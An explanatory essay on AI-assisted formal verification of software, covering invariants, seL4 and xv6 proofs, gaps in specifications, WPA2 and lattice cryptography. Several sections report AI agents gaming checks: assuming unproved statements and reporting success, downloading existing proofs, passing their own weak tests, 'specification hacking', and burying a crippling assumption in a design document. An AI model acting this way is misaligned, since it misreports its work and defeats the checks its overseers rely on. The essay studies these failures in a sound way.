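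Deciding whether the program can ever crash would settle Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem from 1742, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. 凤凰网's *GPT-6 Astra取得哥德巴赫猜想重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes an AI proof in September of a weaker version, which allows any two numbers that each have an odd number of prime factors. Under this version, 20 = 8 + 12 counts because 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, still treated the original as a conjecture on 4 December.

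The program contains a small mistake. Its test for primes accepts the number 1, so the program as printed would pass an even number that is one more than a prime. Goldbach counted 1 as a prime, and the conjecture is unproved in that form too. Pressler had asked readers to ignore possible bugs in his code, but the mistake suggests how easily bugs get in, even when a program is ten lines long and its author is writing about correctness.

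Finite memory settles the question for some versions of the program. With 32-bit integers there are about a billion even numbers to check, and mathematicians have already gone well beyond that. With 64-bit integers there are more than four billion billion, and Pressler wrote that the answer wasn't known. With 128-bit integers the number of cases has 38 digits. An answer exists for every size, but unless someone proves the conjecture, finding it by search becomes infeasible once the integers are a few bytes longer.

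Goldbach's program also shows that splitting a program into modules can help very little. The function that tests for primes is simple and easy to specify exactly, and the function that uses it does almost nothing except subtract and call it twice. The difficulty lies entirely in how the two functions interact.

One objection is that Pressler's example relies on a famous problem in number theory, and browsers rarely contain such problems. He replies that we know the program is hard only because we recognise Goldbach's conjecture. Otherwise it would look like any other ten lines of code, and a programmer would probably assume that somebody could verify it in an afternoon. This is a good point about the limits of intuition, but it doesn't tell us how often ordinary software contains code this hard to verify.

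### Worst cases and the programs people write

These results all concern worst cases, and they apply to people as well as computers. Pressler stresses this to warn programmers that they can't escape the limits by thinking hard. But it is also encouraging, because human engineers have written a great deal of working software under the same limits that an AI faces. They managed because they didn't have to understand arbitrary programs. They chose which programs to write, and mostly wrote ones that they and their colleagues could follow.

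Since 1990, automatic tools called model checkers have been able to handle some systems with more than 10^20 states, because they describe sets of states by a condition instead of listing them. For example, the condition "the last bit is 0" covers half of a machine's states, however many it has. The method works very well for some programs and badly for others, and it is often hard to tell in advance how well it will work on a given program.

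Engineers also translate questions about programs into SAT problems. They create a variable for each bit of the program's state at each step, add rules for how one step leads to the next, and use a solver to check whether a forbidden state can occur. A program with 1,000 bits of state that runs for 100 steps gives a formula with 100,000 variables. If the solver finds a solution, it gives an input that triggers the flaw. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the forbidden state cannot occur in the first 100 steps, but it might occur later.

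The number of variables in a formula is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. Good SAT solvers routinely handle industrial formulas with millions of variables, even though 2^1,000,000 cases would be far too many to check one by one. In 2016 three computer scientists used a solver to show that every way of colouring the whole numbers from 1 to 7,825 red and blue gives all three numbers in some Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5, the same colour. There are more than 10^2,355 colourings, and the computation took two days on a supercomputer. A formula claiming that 20 pigeons can fit into 19 holes, one to a hole, has only 380 variables but defeats the standard solving method. Difficulty also depends on the method, since counting the pigeons and holes is enough to show that this claim is false.

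A capable AI can't beat the worst case, but it might see which method suits a particular piece of code, as a person does with the pigeons. Pressler recommends that researchers study the programs people actually write. He cites a University of Toronto study of catastrophic failures in large distributed systems, which run on many computers at once. In 92% of the failures, the software had reported a non-fatal error and then handled it wrongly. Simple tests of the error-handling code could have exposed the underlying faults in 58%. The researchers also wrote a small checking tool that would have prevented a third of the catastrophic failures in four widely used systems. These failures were not attacks, and attackers look for the rare mistakes that simple tools miss. Still, judging by these figures, a large share of serious faults seems to come from carelessness, and such faults are much easier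 to find than one that depends on a problem like Goldbach's conjecture.

Holley's remark for Mozilla that Firefox is modular, and so not "arbitrarily complex", implies that the browser is far from the worst cases. He is probably right about most of the code. But vulnerabilities often occur where the programmer misunderstood something, so the remaining flaws may be in the parts that are hardest to reason about. Modules in languages such as C++ are also less separate than they look, because a memory error in one can overwrite another's data. Rust and similar languages prevent most errors of this type, which makes the modules more separate.

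Holley's reassurance also lapses if AI-written code outgrows human comprehension, the risk he raised in his footnote.

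## How a proof covers every state, and what AI has done to its cost

Programmers usually convince themselves that code works by finding a reason, such as "the counter never goes past the end of the list", rather than by listing its states. A proof can use the same reason. Such a statement is an *invariant* if it is true when the program starts and every step keeps it true. If the invariant is false in every forbidden state, the program can never reach one.

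The repaired traffic light controller has the invariant "at most one light is green", which describes exactly the four reachable states found by the search. The same invariant would work for a controller with a thousand lights, which has too many possible states to list.

### A loop that fills an array

Suppose a theatre's booking program clears the seating plan every night. The plan is an array, which is a row of n memory slots numbered from 0 to n − 1. A loop writes a 0 into each slot:

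```
i = 0
while i < n:
    seat[i] = 0
    i = i + 1
```

The memory just past the array may hold other data, such as the list of staff who can issue refunds, so the policy is that the loop must never write outside the array.

The invariant is that i is at least 0 and at most n whenever the computer reaches the "while" line. This is true at first because i starts at 0. Now suppose it is true and the loop runs once more. The computer has just checked that i is less than n, so the write to slot i lands inside the array. Adding 1 to i then gives at most n, so the invariant is still true. It therefore holds after any number of passes, and no run writes outside the array.

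This argument works for a theatre of any size. An array of 1,000 one-byte slots can have 256^1,000 different contents, and the proof covers them all without listing them because the position of the write doesn't depend on them. If the programmer had typed `i <= n`, the loop could run with i equal to n, and the proof would fail at the write because there is no slot n.

To prove that the loop also leaves every slot holding 0, we add to the invariant that every slot before slot i holds 0. The loop stops only when i reaches n, so every slot then holds 0. It does stop, because n − i falls by one on each pass.

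Finding an invariant can be much harder than checking it. Suppose n is even and the programmer clears two slots at a time, adding 2 to i on each pass and stopping when i equals n. Here i still never exceeds n, but the old argument no longer proves it. If i were n − 1, the invariant would hold, and the next pass would take i to n + 1. This never happens in a real run because i is always even, but the invariant doesn't rule it out. We have to strengthen the invariant to "i is even and at most n". Then if i isn't n, it is at most n − 2, and the next pass is safe.

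Every program that obeys its policy has an invariant, because the set of states it can reach is an invariant. But that set may have no description much shorter than a list of its states. If NP and PSPACE differ, as most experts believe, some short programs never reach a bad state but have no proof of this short enough to check quickly. Invariants help when somebody can briefly state why a program is safe.

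### From specification to code

The loop's first invariant rules out only one kind of error. To prove *functional correctness*, meaning that a program does exactly what its specification says, engineers often use *refinement*. They write a simple description of the system and a fully detailed one, then prove that the simple description allows every behavior of the detailed one.

For the coffee machine, the simple version keeps a running total of what the guest has drunk and serves a coffee only if the total would stay at three tokens or less. The real program stores a balance in one byte. The statement "balance plus total equals 3" links the two. It is true at the start, when the balance is 3 and the total is 0. A small coffee lowers the balance by one and raises the total by one, and a refused order changes neither, so the statement stays true after every step of the repaired program. The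 simple version never serves more than three tokens' worth, so the real one doesn't either. In the faulty program, a large coffee bought with one token left gives a balance of 255 and a total of 4. The statement is then false, so the proof fails at the step that contains the bug.

The proofs of seL4, a small operating system core, have more layers. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) describes how they connect an abstract specification to an executable one, and then to about 8,700 lines of C. Engineers can prove many security properties about the abstract specification, where the reasoning is simplest, and use these connections to show that the properties also hold for the code.

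### Guarantees that cost less

A programming language can guarantee some invariants without the programmer having to state a theorem. Safe Rust code can't write outside an array, because the compiler adds a check before any access it can't prove is in range, and the program stops if the check fails. The compiler also rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of all security vulnerabilities to memory errors, a figure that probably fits large C and C++ programs better than software in general.

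Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, tried this on the part of Linux that reads the description a USB camera sends about itself. This code had memory errors in 2008 and again in 2024, when attackers used one to unlock phones. Klaus's team at Runtime Verification, a company that checks software, rewrote the code in safe Rust with AI help and fed both versions the same inputs until 54,019 runs showed no difference. When the team put the 2024 flaw back into both versions, the C version wrote outside its memory and the Rust version stopped safely.

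Stopping is better than corrupting memory, but a camera that can halt part of the system is still a nuisance, so the team also wants to prove that the Rust code never stops on a valid description. They have proved the central step, that the code always sets aside enough room for the items it later writes, but they have not finished proving the full theorem.

*Static analysis* examines a program's text without running it. Some analysers discard detail in a way that guarantees they never miss an error of the type they look for. For example, an analyser might record only the lowest and highest value each variable can have. This is enough for the simple theatre loop. In the loop that clears two seats at a time, i is always even, but the recorded range doesn't show that. The analyser therefore allows for i being n − 1 and falsely warns of a write past the end. Programmers have to investigate such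 warnings even though the code is fine.

Some tools respond to a false alarm by adding back just enough detail to rule it out, in this case whether i is odd or even. Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, writes that this is great when it works, but that the tool can keep adding details forever without reaching a proof. He spent about twelve years on methods like these before moving to random testing, because it worked on programs with millions of lines.

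Tools such as Dafny, Verus (for Rust) and SPARK (for Ada) fall between analysers and hand-written proofs. The programmer writes specifications and invariants next to the code, and an automatic solver tries to fill in the rest of the proof. These tools can be fragile. Amazon's engineers have reported that verified code stopped verifying after small, seemingly unrelated edits. For the most intricate arguments, engineers write the whole proof in a *proof assistant*, software such as Isabelle, Lean or Rocq that checks each step.

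### Hard to find, easy to check

Writing proofs has always been the expensive part of verification. Kleppmann's *Prediction* (2025) gives the usual benchmark, seL4, which needed 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for every line of code. For most software, he says, proofs have cost more than the bugs they would prevent, and he expects AI to make verification mainstream by lowering that cost.

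AI suits the job because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. A language model may need hundreds of attempts to find an invariant for a loop, but the checker only has to confirm that the invariant holds at the start and that each step preserves it. The checker rejects wrong answers, so nobody has to trust the model or even read the proof, and a failed attempt wastes only time and money. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, compares finding a proof to looking for a needle in a haystack, which is hard to find but easy to recognise. He says a proof checker can be as short as 300 lines of Python.

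Donaldson considers the objection that searching for proofs is itself intractable. He thinks writing a proof is more like programming than solving a worst-case puzzle, and that this is why language models are good at it.

The argument depends on the model having no way around the checker, and models do look for one. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code by themselves, working on security software in SPARK. When one agent couldn't prove some of the required statements, it told the tool to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent marked sections of code as exempt from proof, which engineers sometimes have good reason to do. *SEVERUS* (Silva, Afonso and colleagues, 2026) reports that in an early trial, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol downloaded the original proofs from the internet in 11 attempts. The researchers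 threw out the results and cut off its internet access.

These evasions are fairly easy to stop, because a separate program can look for forbidden assumptions and changed code. The danger is greater when agents also write the tests. In *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), agents running mostly on Claude Opus 5.5 built verified checking tools, and faulty versions of several tools passed every test the agents had written. Independent review and separate tests caught the faults. The data were not enough to tell whether the agents had made honest mistakes or gamed the tests, but in both cases the remedy is to count only the checks that the agent can't influence.

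### How much of the proof the AI supplies

Reported success rates depend heavily on how much of the work the researchers had already done. The easiest task is to prove a theorem that somebody else has stated, when the necessary *lemmas* (smaller theorems used in the proof) are already available.

Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, AutoReal-Prover, on existing seL4 proofs and tested it on 660 seL4 theorems that weren't in its training data. It proved 341 of them, or 51.67%, with up to 256 attempts at each. The best earlier result, on a different selection of seL4 theorems, was 27%. For each theorem, the model received a list of the definitions and lemmas that the human proof had used. Choosing the right lemmas is a large part of a human expert's work. On one group of 105 theorems, the trained model proved 57 with the list and 24 without it.

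In *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a proof one step at a time. Isabelle carries out each proposed step, other tools discard any position that has a counterexample, and the search continues from the most promising positions left. If the search fails, a standard automatic prover attempts the proof. This system proved 77.6% of a larger set of seL4 theorems, again with the statements and libraries supplied. The standard prover alone proved 40.3%, so many of these theorems can be proved without a language model.

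The theorems the system proved mostly had short proofs, and they account for only 36.2% of the lines in the human proofs. Its success rate was about 20% on theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines. He and colleagues also estimate that the system would save 79.8% of an expert's effort, but 77.6 of those percentage points come from theorems it proved with no help. Because the estimate counts a theorem with a one-line proof the same as one with a hundred-line proof, the 36.2% figure is a better guide to the labour saved.

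Both systems use small models that users can run on their own computers. According to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), general coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex now do better than purpose-built proof systems.

Earlier tests supplied the lemmas, and in one of them Claude Opus 4.5 solved 93.9% of the tasks at an average of $13.65 each. Silva and colleagues tested what happens when the lemmas are missing. They took six Rust projects that already had proofs and removed the proofs in stages. At the first stage, a single lemma lacks its proof. At the last, the agent gets only the code, its specification and general definitions, and has to work out which lemmas it needs.

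GPT-6 Sol, with a limit of $5 per attempt, reached the last stage for 52 of 60 targets, but it could reliably solve only 35% of all the stages because the other eight targets were by far the longest. One of them, a proof that four programs for managing a computer cluster eventually settle into a stable state, has 894 stages, and GPT-6 Sol was reliable up to the 23rd. Its successful proofs restated only about 11% of the lemmas that the researchers had removed, so they were mostly its own work.

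Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, had agents write the code as well. They gave each agent 43 projects with specifications but no code or proofs, and 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but completed only 27 projects. The specifications it didn't prove tended to come in clusters that needed the same few invariants, which it never found. In a few cases, agents replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, slower one that met the same specification. That is sensible for most software, but not for code that has to be fast.

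Newer models do well on separate tasks at low cost. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026), Claude Opus 5 at its low effort setting solved 99 software verification tasks in Lean for $101. Under a stricter check it solved 87, at a little over a dollar each. Newer models can also write a lot of code. The agents in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, for example, produced more than 87,000 lines of Rust for the verified checkers. *AutoSpec* (2026), a November benchmark that includes Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, found that programs working on graphs and matrices were especially hard for every agent.

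In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) translated cryptographic Rust code into Lean so that AI provers could work on it. The provers were good at routine arithmetic and case analysis, and one proved two theorems bounding the result of a scheduling function. The engineers still had to write the specifications, find the loop invariants and choose the mathematical definitions.

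Philipp gave the agents more to do, having them write the code, specifications and proofs while he set the direction and reviewed the specifications. They produced most of a 77,700-line collection of encryption and networking software, for which the prover checked 49,280 statements. Three of the modules took 16 hours of his time and €150 in fees. One of the three took him six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for comparable work. He estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less effort than verifying by hand, but warns that this rests on a single comparison.

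Most of Philipp's collection has only a weak guarantee. The agents proved that some of the basic encryption code computes the right answer. For the newer encryption schemes and all the network protocols, they proved only that the code never overflows a number, reads outside an array or uses data it hasn't set. One module passed every proof although it combined the ingredients of a key in the wrong order, because no specification covered the order. The module failed when Philipp connected it to a standard program.

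In *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026), agents even chose which theorems to prove. On three existing programs, they produced more than 1,200 checked theorems with almost no human labour, and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot. The number of theorems is little evidence of how secure the programs are, because agents can easily state and prove facts that don't matter.

### An operating system for under $3,000

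The most impressive result so far is the proof of xv6, a teaching operating system. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified its existing kernel, the 6,657 lines of C and assembly code that control the hardware and keep programs apart. They started with only an idea, directed Claude agents for 102 days, and finished with about 1.6 million lines of Rocq.

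They proved that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the system can display only "hello world" or one of a list of permitted errors. The theorem covers eight processor cores working at once, interruptions at any instant and power cuts. It applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler. They also proved a related theorem, that the kernel protects itself whatever program the user runs.

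The proof turned up ten bugs in the kernel and one in a search program. One kernel bug was in the counter that tracked how many names a file had, which could overflow. With enough names, the count wrapped around to a negative value, and deleting a name then crashed the kernel.

The agents cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, or under 45 cents per line of kernel code. That figure excludes the rented computers and the researchers' time. It also depends on flat-rate plans. The agents processed 174 billion tokens (chunks of text) of input, which would probably have cost far more at metered prices. If both researchers worked on all 102 days, they spent about 15 minutes per line, roughly a sixteenth of the time that seL4 took. The agents' proof is much longer, at about 190 lines for every line of the kernel.

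Kaashoek and Zeldovich are also leading experts in this kind of proof, and they had to supply the ideas. They typed about 160,000 words of instructions. Several times an agent spent days adding lemmas without getting closer to a proof, because the researchers hadn't yet understood the problem themselves. They threw the work away and started again with a more precise goal. One agent's theorem about recovery from power cuts was worthless because it assumed a fresh disk after every restart. The agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether all the projects were complete.

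The theorems limit what the system may do, but they don't guarantee that it ever does anything. They also don't show that one program can't obtain another's secrets, a guarantee that a security policy would normally require.

### The case for proving more software

Galois, a formal methods company, sees these falling costs as a reason to change how the industry handles vulnerabilities. Its *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* starts from Mozilla's report that it fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in one month, more than in the previous 15 months together. Galois finds this alarming because attackers can use similar AI models and need only one flaw, while optimists see it as progress towards the last bug. A proof removes the attackers' advantage by ruling out every flaw of a given kind, including those nobody has found. Galois wants to start with the most important parts, such as the code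 that separates one program's memory from another's, access controls and encryption.

The company calls a proof "the last patch you need", but that is true only of the proved property, and only until the program changes. The argument for starting with critical components is better, because they are often small, many other programs depend on them, and people broadly agree on what they should do.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants to produce new software this way from the start. A person writes the specification, an AI writes both the code and the proof, and a small checker confirms the result. He calls this "vericoding". In his group's tests, models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. On the easier task of proving existing code correct, the success rate rose from 68% to 96% in a year. He also proposes that people use powerful AI to write verified programs and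 deploy those programs in place of the AI. His group is working on a verified version of the messaging app Signal.

AI is also increasing the amount of code that needs checking. In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026), Lean's creator, de Moura, points out that Anthropic's agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks for under $20,000, and that nobody has formally verified it. The code alone cost under 20 cents a line. By comparison, the 45 cents a line for proving xv6 looks affordable, even if the true figure is several times higher.

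### Code that nobody wrote to be proved

The usual objection to verification at scale is that most existing software was not designed to be verified. Engineers built or redesigned most verified systems with the proof in mind. Ordinary programs depend on old libraries, unusual language features and undocumented workarounds, and verification tools have to handle all of these before anyone can prove anything. Programs also change, and in 1979 Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that verifying a modified program is not necessarily easier than verifying the original. Donaldson cites one new feature in seL4 that required about a person-year of re-verification.

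The xv6 project is good evidence against both halves of this objection. Its kernel wasn't designed for proof, and the researchers changed almost nothing in it except to fix bugs. They also updated the proof for 26 new versions of the code. A typical update took the agent 35 minutes and two instructions, and the slowest took about 12 hours. Most of the code changes were small, so they don't show how much work a major new feature would take.

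But xv6 is also a tidy program written for students to read. Linux has roughly 40 million lines and grew under very different conditions. At 45 cents a line, verifying it would cost $18 million, less than many companies spend on security. But proofs may grow faster than the code. Donaldson cites a study of seL4 and other large projects in which the size of a proof rose with the square of the size of the statement it proved. If the cost of verifying a whole system rose with the square of its length, Linux would cost more than $100 billion. The two estimates differ by a factor of 6,000, and nobody has verified an ordinary program large enough to show which is closer.

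Defenders don't need to settle this before they start. Klaus's team copied one small part out of Linux, rewrote it and left the rest unchanged, and plans to do the same for other code that reads data from devices. This approach focuses on the code attackers can reach most easily. Maintainers must also accept the replacement, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists adoption as a separate barrier, even when the verified code already exists.

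## Specifications that leave something out

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so an incomplete specification can make a useless program provably correct. Suppose a programmer needs a routine that sorts numbers but specifies only that no number in the output may be smaller than the one before it. A routine that always returns an empty list satisfies this specification. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so a one-line proof covers every input.

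The programmer can exclude this routine by adding to the specification. For the input 3, 1, 2, each version still allows the following output:

| The output must be in order, and | Output allowed for 3, 1, 2 |
|---|---|
| nothing else | the empty list |
| have the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| have the same length and contain only numbers from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| contain each number exactly as often as the input does | 1, 2, 3 and nothing else |

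With the last clause added, the proof for a routine that returns the empty list fails, because the input contains a 3 and the output doesn't. Only a routine that sorts its input can now pass.

Even the last version doesn't limit how long the routine takes. It also lets the routine leave a copy of the numbers in memory, which matters if they are salaries and another user can read that memory. Coding agents use such gaps when they swap in an algorithm that is easier to verify. In five such cases that Ye and colleagues examined, the agents proved all 250 specifications for their own algorithms, but only 201 for the originals. One agent's program tried every possible ordering and kept the best.

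### Who decides which states are bad

Finite memory doesn't help with these gaps. An exhaustive search checks every state a program can reach against a rule about which states are forbidden, and somebody has to supply that rule. The search of the traffic light controller reported the state 101, in which the north-south and pedestrian lights are both green, because the council had forbidden it. Many cities deliberately let pedestrians cross alongside parallel traffic, and the same controller would be working properly there. The controller's eight states allow 2^8 = 256 lists of forbidden states. The search works with any of them, and you can't tell from the controller which one the council wants.

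Spring's address-lookup (DNS) server is also sound or vulnerable depending on whom its owner meant it to serve. If one company runs it for the public and another runs an identical copy for its own office, a complete search would give both the same list of things a stranger can make the server do, but only the second company would find a vulnerability in that list.

Spring adds that such differences are often legitimate, so the owners haven't necessarily forgotten anything. The unwritten part of a policy is hard to define because it also covers ways around the rules that nobody had thought of. His analysis leaves out design flaws, where software does the wrong thing even though its code and settings contain no mistakes, for example because people use it in circumstances its designers never considered.

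### What the Wi-Fi proofs left out

The best-known gap of this kind was in WPA2, the protocol that protects many Wi-Fi networks. When a device joins a network, it exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh key, which the two then use to encrypt their traffic. In 2005 five researchers, including Anupam Datta and John Mitchell, proved that this handshake produces a secret key even if an attacker tampers with or replays the messages. Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes the proof as apparently correct. Other cryptographers had proved that the encryption is secure as long as the sender never reuses a nonce, a number meant to be used only once with a given key.

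Vanhoef (2017), in *Key Reinstallation Attacks*, showed that WPA2 could fail to keep traffic private even though researchers had proved its handshake and its encryption secure. He pointed out that they had never proved anything about the two together. The handshake proof covered the secrecy of the key, which did stay secret. The encryption proof assumed that nonces never repeat. Neither proof included the rule that links them, which is that a device must not install the same key twice.

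The first published proof for the repaired protocol came three years later, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020). The paper models the handshake together with the encryption, the sleep mode and the handling of group keys, which the standard spreads over more than 3,000 pages. Earlier models of this type treated encryption as perfect, but this one lets the attacker exploit a repeated nonce. Vanhoef's attacks work in the model when the repairs are left out. With the repairs included, Cremers and colleagues proved that the keys stay secret and that the protocol meets its stated guarantees.

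The 2020 model still left out weak passwords. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) reports a small change that lets the modelled attacker guess common passwords. The automatic prover then found a second known weakness, called PMKID, which the 2020 analysis hadn't shown.

In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) explain why such results surprise the public. When researchers call a system "proved secure", they usually mean that it withstands an attacker with certain listed powers, but most other people take the phrase to cover every possible attack. A proof still helps when its assumptions turn out to be false, because people can look for flaws in those assumptions. The encryption proofs stated the condition about nonces, so anybody who had asked what guaranteed it might have found the gap before 2017.

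### Hard problems that nobody has proved hard

The security of verified cryptographic code also depends on the assumption that nobody will find a fast way to solve the mathematical problem behind the algorithm. The proof shows that the code computes the algorithm in the standard but, as Philipp notes, not that the algorithm is secure. Cryptographers can't yet replace the assumption with a proof, because proving that a family of ciphers stays hard to break as the keys grow would also prove that P and NP differ.

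In November 2026 Anthropic seriously tested the assumption. Much of the new "post-quantum" cryptography, which is meant to resist quantum computers, relies on lattices, regular grids of points in spaces with hundreds of dimensions. Certain lattice problems, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, seem very hard. The American standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA use lattices with extra algebraic structure, which makes the standards more efficient. Ryan (2026) explains in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the most practical attacks had until then ignored this structure, and that cryptographers had estimated the strength of the standards as if it gave attackers no help.

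Anthropic's AI-found algorithm does use the structure. The standards build their lattices from blocks of size n. For a fixed number of blocks, the algorithm takes about n^(log n) steps on a quantum computer, up to a constant in the exponent. This grows much more slowly than the exponential time cryptographers expected. But the standards keep n at 256 and add blocks to gain strength, and at that size the algorithm is useless. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, estimates that the algorithm would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions.

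The panel expects the attack to improve soon, and doesn't know whether improvements will ever threaten the standards. It recommends that organisations keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, choose the highest security level they can support and make each algorithm easy to replace. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, says it remains confident in its standards. Anthropic also reported finding no better attack on lattices without the extra structure. The panel counts this as meaningful evidence that those lattices are secure, and people trust all ciphers on the same basis, after determined searches for attacks have failed.

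Apple has verified its implementations of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, and Philipp reports that the work uncovered a real defect. But if somebody found a practical attack on ML-KEM, attackers could read the data it protects, even though Apple's proofs would remain true and the code would still match the standard exactly.

Something similar may already be happening to older cryptography. On 2 December American security agencies announced that AI companies had found weaknesses in some systems now in use, though *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes them as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a British official called the discovery valid but declined to name the algorithms. Three days after the American announcement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their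 researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed". The two companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, having previously allowed several years for the move.

Searching a program's code for bugs would not have found these weaknesses, because the program may implement its algorithm perfectly. Correcting the code would not fix them either, so everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from the British cyber security agency NCSC, therefore advises organisations to build systems that can change algorithms.

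### Software that did as it was told

Many break-ins need no flaw in the software or the mathematics. MTS, drawing on an interview with Zack Korman about the risks companies face, says that most security incidents are of this kind and often begin with a misleading email, but it gives no figures. Its main example is Mini Shai-Hulud, a worm that spread in 2026 around the time Anthropic announced Mythos. The attackers stole credentials from people who could publish certain public SAP software packages and used those credentials to add the worm. It then collected credentials from the people it reached and spread to other packages.

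The site that distributes such packages accepts a new version from anyone who presents the right credentials. Its owners would like to accept only versions that the real maintainer wants to publish, but no program can check this directly. A thief and a maintainer who send the same input put the machine into the same state, so a search of the state space can't tell the two cases apart. Adding a clause to the specification, which worked for the sorting routine, doesn't help here.

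Engineers can make the two situations look different to the machine by asking for more evidence, such as a physical security key or a second person's approval. They can also reduce what each credential allows, so that a thief gains less. MTS attributes part of the worm's spread to the permissions organisations had granted. An exhaustive search can list everything each account can reach, but somebody in the organisation still has to decide which accounts need that access. None of these measures fully prevents deception, since a maintainer fooled by an attacker may present the key and approve the release in good faith.

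### Whether AI can write the specification

AI has made proofs much easier to produce, so more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. Researchers have begun to test whether models can do that too.

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, gave models 581 programming-contest problems in ordinary English and asked them to write only the specification. In one example from the paper, a program must find the first place where a number occurs in a sorted list. It is easy to write a specification that leaves out "first" and requires only that the number be at the position returned. Given the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 and the number 20, that specification accepts all three positions of 20, not just the first.

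Researchers tested whether AI models could write faithful specifications for programming contest problems. They checked each specification against the contest's own tests and against inputs that competitors had designed to break one another's programs. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote a faithful specification for 77.8% of the problems, and the other leading models did so for 51.1% to 57.8%. Models often failed to specify problems that they could write a correct program for. Newer models will probably score higher. But contest problems are unusually easy to specify, because their authors have already written down every requirement. Few owners of real software have done that for their security policies.

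When a model writes the code, the specification and the proof, a successful proof is even weaker evidence. *VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,716 such attempts. In one, the task was to return the shortest list from a collection of lists. The specification required the answer to have the right length but not to come from the collection, so for the lists [1, 2] and [3] it would accept [9]. Of the attempts that passed the verifier, 23.6% had problems that concrete examples exposed, and only 42.3% passed every further check.

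The second figure probably overstates the problem. In one check, the verifier had to prove that the model's specification was equivalent to a reference, but a failed proof doesn't establish that the two differ. In most of these failures, the verifier couldn't show that the model's version was as permissive as the reference. A specification that guarantees more than the reference does no harm if the code already meets it.

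Models also copy mistakes from the code into the specifications they write. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, 2026) gave GPT-5.5 and two other models a written requirement together with a program that might be wrong. For some of the wrong programs, the models wrote a specification that was too weak to expose the error or that described what the faulty program did, so the program passed verification. More elaborate prompting reduced the problem without removing it, and checking the code by reasoning in ordinary language was a better way to tell whether it met the requirement.

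Training can make this worse if it rewards any program that verifies. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis, describes an experiment in which one specification required only that the answer not be negative, so a program that always returned the same number passed. The thesis calls this "specification hacking". A closer look at early training results that had seemed promising showed that the models were exploiting such holes. The remedy was to filter the weak specifications out of the training problems.

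Philipp's agents made a mistake that was harder to notice. For one post-quantum encryption scheme, an agent wrote a routine that packed a message two bits at a time, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The code passed every proof, as well as the official tests for the smallest version. Only the tests for the larger versions exposed the error.

For larger systems, *Specula* (2026) reports that AI-written models of existing code often omit important behaviour and include states that the real system never reaches. Agents find it even harder to identify the invariants the code should maintain, because programmers rarely write them down. For well-known protocols, the agents tend to use the textbook version, even where the programmers deliberately departed from it.

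AI does better as one of several checks than as the only judge. When Agarwal and colleagues asked a model to review specifications, it missed 26% of the faults that their tests caught. A verifier can also run simple mechanical checks, such as whether a specification is so loose that every output satisfies it, or whether its conditions on the input are impossible to meet, in which case any program passes. Checks of this sort also find human errors. In *VerusEval*, screening flagged 61 of the 762 reference specifications as suspicious, and reviewers judged 36 of those to be probably defective. After one of them was repaired, ten of the eleven AI-written specifications that had failed against the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

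*Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) argues that the person who wants the software must check the formal specification, because only that person knows what they intended. This is demanding. Murray and van Oorschot report that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week to understand the main theorem about seL4 well enough to teach it in two lectures. The 2025 paper therefore proposes writing specifications in a formal language that reads almost like English.

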